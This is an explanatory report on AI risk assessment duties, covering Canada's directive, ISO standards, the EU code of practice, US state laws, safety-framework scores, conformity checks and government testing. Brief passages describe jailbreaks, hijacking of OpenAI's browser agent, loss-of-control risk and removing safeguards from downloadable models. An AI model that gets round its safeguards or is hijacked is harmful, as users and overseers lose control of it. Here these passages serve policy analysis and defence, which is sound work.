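Canada's timing is the best of the three. A department completes the questionnaire when it starts designing the system, while the design is still easy to change. It completes it again before launch, to check that the answers match what it built. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to publish the final results, so a tenants' association can read them without having to request them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also calls for a new assessment after a significant modification. A good duty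 for the benefit tool would combine these rules with California's named approvers, 45-day limit and retention period.

#### The voluntary counterpart

An organisation not subject to these laws can use ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on AI impact assessment published in 2025. It covers when to assess a system and who should carry out and approve the assessment. The organisation then documents the system, its data and model, the setting, the people it may affect, foreseeable failures and misuse, and measures in response. An annex contains a sample template.

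ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it. It supports ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, which requires certified organisations to assess the impact of their AI systems. The organisation sets the deadlines and decides whether to publish the assessment. A legislator could refer to ISO/IEC 42005 for what an assessment should contain and put the rules on deadlines, signatures and publication in the law.

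Users of ISO's texts should be careful about how they record benefits. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) points out that ISO's general vocabulary of risk includes positive effects, while the AI Act's definition covers only harm. ISO/IEC 42005 also has organisations list benefits alongside harms. If the agency lists "decisions in two days" as a benefit and "wrongful refusals" as a harm, it should also record which families experience each.

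### How to recognise a box-ticking assessment

The AI Act pushes firms towards paperwork. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues split Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 requirements, and four specialists classified them. Most required a process or a document, and only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data.

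Compare entry H-07 with this version, which fills in the same kind of form:

> Risk: bias. Likelihood: low. Severity: medium. Control: human oversight. Residual risk: acceptable.

A risk assessment entry for a housing benefit system can be accurate without containing anything specific to housing benefit. An inspector can test for this by putting another product's name in the entry. If it would fit an exam-scoring system or a recruitment tool equally well, whoever wrote it probably never looked at how the housing benefit system fails.

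Dates are the next thing to check. If the agency signed the contract in March and completed the assessment the day before launching the tool in June, the assessment is unlikely to have influenced the purchase or the design. An acceptability criterion dated after the test result is worse, because the provider may have chosen the criterion to fit the result.

The inspector can then ask what the assessment changed. A real assessment nearly always leads to changes, such as a feature that the provider removed, a second test, a delayed launch or a use that the agency ruled out. If a file lists 40 hazards and none of them led to a change, either the first design was unusually good or the assessment was not thorough.

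The inspector can also learn from the consultation records. "We engaged with stakeholders" could refer to a meeting with the software supplier. A useful record names the tenants' association, quotes its objection to the three-week wait, and gives the agency's answer. If the records show no disagreement at all, the inspector should call a few of those consulted to check.

None of these signs proves an assessment is worthless, and a careful small agency may write a short, plain file. The most reliable check is to compare the file with what happened. The inspector can take ten successful appeals from the past year and look for each cause in the hazard register. If six of the ten families lost their benefit because of seasonal or daily pay, and the register has no entry for it, the agency and the provider have to reopen their assessments, even if the forms look complete.

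## Assessing general-purpose and frontier models

The benefit tool may run on a general-purpose model that another company trained. That company couldn't have written entry H-07, because it doesn't know that anyone will use its model to read payslips. If it assessed the model by intended purpose, it would need a separate hazard register for each use, and customers would keep inventing new uses.

Those registers would also miss the gravest cases. Considering foreseeable misuse was a short step at the start of the benefit tool's assessment, but it is a large part of the work for a frontier model, because some of the worst harms would come from people who want to cause them. The estimate for seasonal workers multiplied four figures, each of which the provider could look up or test. That method doesn't work here, because nobody has records of how many people would try to build a biological weapon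 if a model helped them, or how often they would succeed.

Developers and regulators name a few severe harms, work out which capabilities a model would need to cause each one, and test for those capabilities. They also set thresholds in advance at which the model needs stronger safeguards, and a rule for deciding whether to release it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reproduces an example from Meta that links a harm to a scenario and a capability. The harm is the automated takeover of a well-protected company network. In the scenario, an attacker uses the model to break into a fully patched network and hold its data to ransom, for much less than criminals charge for such a service. The capability is solving complex hacking exercises at a professional level, which Meta can test for before any such attack happens.

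This method doesn't replace assessing the benefit tool itself. Nannini and colleagues explain that EU law regulates a model and a system built on it separately, so the tool's provider still has to do all the work described in the previous section.

### The EU's code of practice

The most detailed rules of this kind are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025 and reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it over nine months for models with systemic risk, assuming that the underlying duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over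 lab incidents* (2026) describes incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic soon after that date as a first test of the duties.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, and none exists for general-purpose models. Lawyers disagree about what a developer gains by following the code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) states that it brings a presumption of conformity. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) interprets the Act more narrowly, and this interpretation fits the text better.

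A developer that signs the code must produce two main documents, a safety framework that covers all its models and a model report that shows how it applied the framework to one of them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares them to documents that companies already publish. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model.

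#### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also list other risks its model could pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and child sexual abuse material. A risk stays on the list only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would have a significant impact on the EU market, and could spread widely through other companies' products.

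Suppose 300 agencies use benefit tools built on the same model, and the model misreads irregular wages in every tool. The error would be widespread, but a much weaker model could make the same mistake, so the developer could probably leave it out of the risk assessment. The assessment must include the four named risks, whatever the developer concludes. The developer then writes scenarios for each remaining risk.

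#### Analysing them

The developer gathers outside evidence, such as past incidents and forecasts, and tests the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody predicted. The developer then works out how the harm could unfold and estimates its probability and severity.

The code doesn't require the estimate to contain a number. It accepts "moderate", or a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high impact", which has all the faults of matrices described earlier. For rare catastrophes, an estimate in words may be honest, since a precise figure would mostly be a guess. But an inspector can't tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "unlikely".

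The rules on test evidence are stronger. For each relevant test, the model report must include at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. Officials can sometimes tell from these samples whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the testers set up the task badly.

#### Deciding whether they are acceptable

For each named risk, the developer must define *tiers* based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The framework must also include an estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, which gives the authorities some warning.

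The developer then compares its results with the tiers, adding a safety margin because tests often miss part of what a model can do. Suppose its next cyber tier starts at 10 successful attacks out of 20 on a simulated company network, and the new model manages 8. After each of the last two releases, outside researchers with better methods got two more attacks to work than the developer's own testers had. A margin of two brings the new model's score to 10, so the developer should treat it as having reached the tier.

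A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. However, the signatory chooses the tiers and the margin itself. In the example, it could have set the tier at 15 attacks and released the same model without further safeguards, as long as it had a justification for the higher number.

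#### Reducing them

The code lists possible safeguards, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse some requests, and giving access only to vetted users. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" against people who try to get around them, but the code sets no maximum rate of successful attempts.

The code is more exact about theft. It requires developers to protect their models against insiders and outside attackers. It defines the outside attackers as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A company could test its defences by hiring such a team to try to break in. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

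#### Reporting

A developer must send its model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time the model goes on sale. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The list is one of the most useful requirements in the code because it makes clear when to reopen the assessment. If a developer writes "we assume that nobody outside the company can remove the safeguards", news that an outsider has removed them should prompt a new review.

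Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

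The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer could delay the deadlines by not looking for incidents, so the code also requires developers to check police reports, the media and research papers for them.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries of the two documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

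CSET describes the chapter as a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". That seems right for the process, which is much fuller than what most companies had promised, but doubtful for the level of safety. The code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as best. If there are only 5 to 15 such developers, a few companies' habits can set the benchmark. The code often requires the "state of the art", which must go beyond best practice, but an inspector would need to know the research well to show that a company had fallen short of it.

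### From "clear responsibilities" to a checklist

Measure 8.1, under Commitment 8 of the code, requires a developer to "clearly define responsibilities" for systemic risk across all levels of the organisation. On its own, this duty is easy to sign up to but hard to inspect. A company could try to meet it with a paragraph stating that safety is everyone's job.

The code partly solves the problem by naming four responsibilities and describing an arrangement that counts as compliance. The last column of the table adds evidence an inspector could ask for.

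| Responsibility | Arrangement that counts as compliance | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee or independent body oversees risk management | Its mandate and minutes |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or products manage the risks these create | Their names and those of the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive monitors the process and does not run research or product development | Job description and organisation chart |
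| Assurance | A named person or committee, with an internal audit team or equivalent, tells the board whether the process is adequate | Audit plan and latest report |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it finds the greatest need for clarification there. It interprets the measure by its wording, legal context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into priorities and a detailed checklist.

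These ways of reading can lead to different answers. Suppose a company appoints a chief risk officer who doesn't run research but reports to the head of research, who also sets her bonus. The measure's wording allows this, since she has no research duties, but its purpose counts against it, because she would have to challenge the person who decides her pay. A good checklist would therefore cover both whether the company has a risk officer and whom that officer reports to.

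Many companies would have failed even the simple version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' published frameworks, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. Seven of the twelve also scored 0% for internal audit. Yet *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that internal audit is already standard in listed companies and public institutions, and examines how it could provide the assurance that Commitment 8 requires.

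A completed checklist wouldn't show that the arrangement works, because a company could meet all four conditions and still ignore the risk officer's advice. The conditions don't give her a veto over release. The inspector should also ask for the last release decision in which someone objected, and what happened next.

### What other laws require in writing

The table compares the code with three laws.

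| | Write down | Publish | Report to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Framework; report on each model | Summaries, where necessary | Both documents; serious incidents in 2 to 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Framework on thresholds, safeguards, security, governance and internal use | Framework; report on each new model, with a summary of the risk assessment | Summaries of internal-use assessments, normally every three months; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
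| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Framework similar to California's | Framework; report on each new model | Incidents in 72 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Risk assessment and mitigation over the model's life; a system for handling incidents | Nothing under this duty | Results to the science ministry |

All four let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. According to CSIS, California and New York also let the developer choose whether to use outside evaluators, and only require it to disclose whether it did. Illinois's law, S.B. 315, requires outside evaluation.

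South Korea is unusual in making the assessment itself a legal duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found risk assessment provisions in sixteen of its twenty jurisdictions, but outside the EU and South Korea, all the compulsory ones were in bills that had not yet passed. The Korean results go to the ministry, so outsiders have less material to criticise than in California.

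#### Publishing a framework and meeting a standard

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. As quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the law requires the developer to describe how it approaches its thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't state what those thresholds should be.

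Legally binding developers to their own safety frameworks can penalize those who write precise ones. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model if testers get past its safeguards on biological weapons in more than 1% of attempts. Another promises "appropriate safeguards" for models that pose "significant risk". Testers get past both companies' safeguards in 3% of attempts, and both release their models. The first has broken its own framework and may have broken the law. The second probably hasn't, although its model is just as dangerous. The first company then has a reason to make its next framework vaguer.

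A duty to meet a standard would apply the 1% limit to both. Legislators have mostly avoided imposing such a duty. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law drops the ban. CSIS finds that the most demanding approaches in US states failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

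The EU code falls between the two. It requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, so a developer that wrote only "significant risk" would break the requirement, but one that chose a very high tier might still meet it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have required safeguards, much as the US already does for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The agencies and laboratories would have six months to publish the levels, which is very fast given how long the EU's committee has taken over easier questions. A rushed limit could be wrong for everyone at once, but a public limit would at least remove the incentive to make vague promises.

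Until a government sets such limits, much depends on how authorities interpret existing laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will matter in the rest of the US and abroad. California could usefully issue guidance that a threshold description is incomplete unless an outsider could use it to determine whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### How the frameworks score

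*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, is the most detailed study of what companies have promised. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted partly from aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

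| Area | Median | Highest company | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors. That score is 54%, three times the median, and reaching it wouldn't require inventing any new practices.

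All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company doesn't state what probability of such a harm it would accept. A company that tolerated a 1% chance a year could use the same definition as one that tolerated a chance of one in a million.

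No company published a measurable target for its safeguards either, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

The results also depend on whether a study counts commitments or grades how strong they are. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies, but the SaferAI study gave no company more than 50% for a clear commitment to stop. xAI's policy, for example, states only that the company "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

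The scores have limits. The study judged documents, so a careless company with a good writer could outscore a careful one with a short framework. It also checked whether a threshold existed, but not whether it was strict enough. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third with 24%. The study used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

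The most recent comparable grades are from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of summer 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic led in five of six areas, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. TIC's en la Web's *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. It attributes the decline in grades to companies withdrawing earlier commitments.

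The index uses 37 indicators, many of which cover companies' conduct rather than their documents, so a C+ can't be converted into a percentage on SaferAI's scale. Both assessments, however, rate the leading companies well above the weakest but still far from good.

### Why developers prefer flexible wording

Developers have a reasonable case for flexibility. Microsoft says in its framework, as quoted by METR, that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. A test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may be too easy next year, and a company that had committed to it would be stuck with a useless measure. Cohere similarly says it leaves out some risks altogether because research on their likelihood is still immature.

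Competition is another reason. Anthropic's 2025 policy let it consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little risk of its own. If every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, even if each is right that it adds little risk by itself.

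*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts that giving companies discretion may be practical when the science is uncertain, but objects that outsiders then can't predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate, or establish afterwards whether it kept its word. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but their safety reports present these decisions as technical findings. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these decisions, which would make them visible without dictating what developers decide.

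This would help people compare companies, though a company could disclose a bad decision and keep it. It would be better to let developers change their thresholds but control how they do it. A duty could require developers to set a number or a named test for each threshold before the results are in. A developer that later changed a threshold would have to publish the old one, the new one and the reason. The EU code already requires a changelog for each framework, but the public may see only a summary. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines material from the code and SB 53, so a company wouldn't have to start from nothing.

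### Internal use, agents and later changes

#### Use before release

A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do. During that time, the model could write code for the company's systems or help train its successor, and someone could steal it. An assessment due on the release date comes too late to address these risks.

The EU code covers internal use in principle, because its decision rule applies to "use" by the developer as well as to release. But the full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market. Until then, the code requires lighter tests at points the developer chooses, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation. SB 53 requires the framework to cover risks from internal use, and the regular summaries it requires give the state some information about models that nobody outside the company has seen.

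Under a better duty, a model's access would determine when the full assessment is due. The developer would have to complete the same assessment as for a public release before letting a model change the company's code, run experiments unsupervised or access the files of other models. An inspector could check this by comparing the date of the assessment with the access logs.

#### Agents

A model that only answers questions may become far more dangerous when someone gives it software tools, a memory and a budget. The code therefore requires developers to consider, as far as they can foresee, which software others will connect to the model and how much computation they will let it use. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no detailed guidance specifically on agents.

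The number of attempts matters as much as the tools. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts to break into a test network. A report of "2%" looks reassuring. But an attacker can run 100 copies, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A risk assessment duty should make the developer state which tools the agent had during testing, how long it ran, how many attempts it made and what they cost. It should also require a test with the resources a serious attacker could afford.

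#### Changes after assessment

Under the code, a developer must update the model report if something seriously weakens its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, more computation for each answer, a serious incident, or better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

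These are good triggers, but the developer judges whether a change is "material". Some companies have already committed to simpler triggers. Naver's framework calls for an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. A law could combine a fixed interval with a short list of events that always require reassessment, such as access to a new type of tool or a score increase of more than five percentage points on a stored set of dangerous tasks.

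None of these triggers helps much once a developer has let the public download a model. Other people can then remove the safeguards with a little extra training, and the developer can't recall the copies. The assessment of such a model before release should include versions that testers have retrained to be dangerous.

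## Checks before release

The benefit tool's provider can complete its risk file, run every test and still be wrong about what the results show. Before the agency starts using the tool, someone has to check whether the evidence supports the provider's claims. This could be the provider's own staff, an outside auditor or a government laboratory.

| | Self-assessment | Outside audit | Government testing |
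|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff time | A fee, plus staff time to answer questions | Public money, plus staff time |
| Independence | None | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | No money from the developer, but possible political pressure |
| Access | Everything the provider has | Whatever the law or the contract grants | Whatever the law grants or the developer agrees to |
| What it can establish | Whether the provider followed its procedures and met its own limits | Whether the evidence supports the provider's claims | Whether a model has a particular dangerous ability |

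The provider's staff know the tool best, but they share its designers' blind spots. A team that forgot delivery riders when it wrote the hazard register will probably forget them again when it checks the register.

How much an outside auditor can find depends on which records they can see. In the earlier trial, the provider counted 12 wrongful refusals among 4,000 families. An auditor with only the summary can recalculate the percentages, but one with the case files might notice that the caseworkers saw the tool's answer before deciding for themselves, in which case the true number of wrongful refusals is probably higher.

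Government testers are most useful for the most serious risks, because judging whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work may require classified knowledge that few private auditors have. Government testers are unlikely to spend time on systems used to decide housing benefit claims.

### The EU's two routes

Article 43 of the AI Act sets out two procedures for conformity assessment. Under *internal control*, the provider itself verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and checks its technical documentation against the requirements for the system. It also confirms that the system's design process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

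Under the second procedure, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It has access to the training and test data, and can demand more tests or run its own. It can ask for the trained model only after trying all other reasonable ways of checking.

| System | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses outside biometrics, such as benefits, hiring and exams | The provider |
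| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if these texts don't exist or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body; for police, immigration and asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes its place |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under that law, often a notified body |

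The benefit tool's provider therefore checks its own work, signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No outside body has to check the tool, even though it can lead to a family losing its flat, whereas a program that guesses a museum visitor's mood may need an outside check. According to the Act's recitals, notified bodies have a narrow role in this first phase because outside certifiers have limited experience with these risks. That is a fair reason to start with few systems, but it would have been better to choose them by the severity of the possible harm than by their technology.

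The late standards also affect who must do the checks. The only standard cited so far concerns the provider's organisation, and providers of biometric systems cannot choose internal control without cited standards for accuracy and data. If those are still missing when the duties begin, every such provider will need a notified body.

National authorities designate notified bodies, and the Commission must list them in a public database called NANDO. The number of bodies designated for AI changes, so providers should rely on the database rather than a printed figure. They should also check what each body may assess. A body that already certifies medical devices can check the AI requirements only if its national authority has confirmed that it meets the Act's conditions on independence and competence.

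A shortage of notified bodies could delay products. If 200 biometric systems needed certificates and ten bodies could each finish eight a year, certifying them all would take two and a half years. The bodies would be under pressure to work faster, and providers would have a reason to choose the least strict one.

A notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors and may not sell advice that conflicts with its role. Its certificates last at most four years for listed uses and five for products. Under either procedure, a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

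### Researchers certify their own system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) showed how much self-assessment can find by assessing a facial emotion recognition system in an art installation, improving it and assessing it again. Visitors to the installation watch a film while a webcam records their faces, and the plot changes according to whether they look angry, afraid, calm or surprised.

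The researchers used the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers assessed only reliability and fairness. Some of the other areas also carried a medium risk, but they did not have time to assess them.

The model had to be rebuilt because nobody maintained the original software any more. Its documentation reported accuracy, and the rebuilt version chose the right emotion about 54% of the time, which seems mediocre but usable. Further tests showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was only 27%, when guessing among four emotions would give 25%. Its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options.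 An assessor who read only the documentation would have missed that the model gave nearly equal probability to all four emotions for every face.

The training photographs also lacked information on age, race or sex, so nobody could compare results between groups. The researchers used another program to estimate these characteristics, added a third collection of photographs and built a larger model.

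| Measure | First model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2%, against a minimum of 60% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improved model was right for 69.8% of female faces and 66.2% of male faces. The largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points, which the researchers considered acceptable. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for both areas.

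The assessment clearly led to a better product, but an outside auditor would probably have questioned at least two of the results. One was the accuracy for people aged 70 and over, which was only 45.6%, more than 20 percentage points below the other age groups. Autischer and colleagues left this uncorrected because they could not find more photographs and because older people are not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that other uses would require a solution first. Their decision may be reasonable for an artwork, but it also means that the people who built the system decided which group's errors were acceptable.

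The other result is higher confidence, which they treat as a sign of reliability. A well-calibrated model that is 79% confident on average should be right about 79% of the time. If the figure covers all the model's answers, this one is overconfident by about ten points. That would be a serious fault in a tool that sends only its "uncertain" cases to a caseworker, because it would send too few.

Completing the catalogue did not establish that the system conformed to the Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. Filling it in is also not one of the procedures in Article 43, which end in an EU declaration of conformity. The researchers would still have needed a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after release. And because the Act lists emotion recognition under biometrics, they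 could not have used internal control without the missing standards. They recommend the catalogue as preparation, and the improvements they made to the system support that recommendation.

### What a management certificate covers

A provider can also show customers a certificate for its quality management system. EN 18286 is the European standard for these systems. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, links the standard to the Act's requirement for a quality management system (Article 17).

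The contents list of the October 2025 draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), indicates what an auditor would examine. The clauses cover the provider's compliance strategy, staff competence, design, testing, data management, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents. The draft defines a complaint as a statement that a system breaks the rules or has caused harm. An auditor at the benefit tool's provider could therefore ask what happened after the agency reported that eleven delivery riders had won their appeals. If nobody had reopened entry H-07 in the hazard register, the auditor would have found a failure in the provider's procedures.

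Certification bodies already sell audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the international counterpart, published in December 2023. The standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, and the organisation decides which of its activities its management system covers. A customer should therefore read the scope on the certificate. A software company's valid certificate could cover its recruitment products but not the team that builds the benefit tool.

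Customers also need to know whether the certifier was competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, which already cover impartiality. Auditors must understand AI as well as auditing, and the certification body must plan enough time for the work. This should help to exclude certifiers who can only check that a policy exists.

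Even an excellent audit of a company's management system doesn't measure how often the product fails. The auditor picks some records and checks whether the company followed its own procedures. If the register for a welfare agency's benefit tool lists 40 hazards and the auditor opens three at random, the chance of seeing the entry on irregular wages is 7.5%. Even then, the auditor may only confirm that the provider tested the hazard and a director signed the result, without running any applications through the tool. EN 18286 aims at compliance with everything the Act requires of providers, so a well-run management system should catch many faults. But the certificate only shows that the company has a way of catching them, so the agency still needs the test results to know how many families the tool wrongly refuses.

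### Government testing

Two government laboratories test frontier models, and developers have given both of them access by agreement.

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The first agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the institute in August 2024, provided for access to their major new models before and after release. Because such agreements are voluntary, a developer can refuse, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires it to give CAISI a model.

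The center's testers had access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user, before its release in July 2025. This early access taught them how the product worked and helped them find two new security flaws, but they found the flaws by attacking the released version, when customers were already using it. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

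Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an industry pledge, promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Each developer can presumably still choose which ones.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before and after release, but it is not a regulator and depends on cooperation. On 13 October 2026, a House of Commons committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had just told the committee that they left over safety concerns.

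The committee's report followed on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and three of them concern checks before release:

- The government has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
- Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it.

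The committee values AISI's work, but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public and company assessments differ. If AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous to sell, a developer who disagreed could release it anyway. The committee lists the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap.

A right to test would achieve little on its own. Without evidence from the developer, AISI's staff would have to look for every danger themselves in the weeks before a launch. If the developer first had to set out its own case, the staff could concentrate on its weakest parts. Someone would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the committee says this must be the government, accountable to Parliament.

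Checks before release are harder to enforce when the developer is abroad, and the committee notes that firms based in the US and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The UK could still make testing a condition of selling a model there. That would work for a company with British customers, but not for a model that anyone can download from abroad.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

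METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had much deeper access to Anthropic in 2026. It wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to assess each model before its successor arrives.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. That is about 27 weeks of work for one person, on one question at one company. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

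#### What internal access corrected

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR could read. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

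A result of 1.97 can truthfully be reported as "not yet 2", but the two leave a reader with very different impressions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

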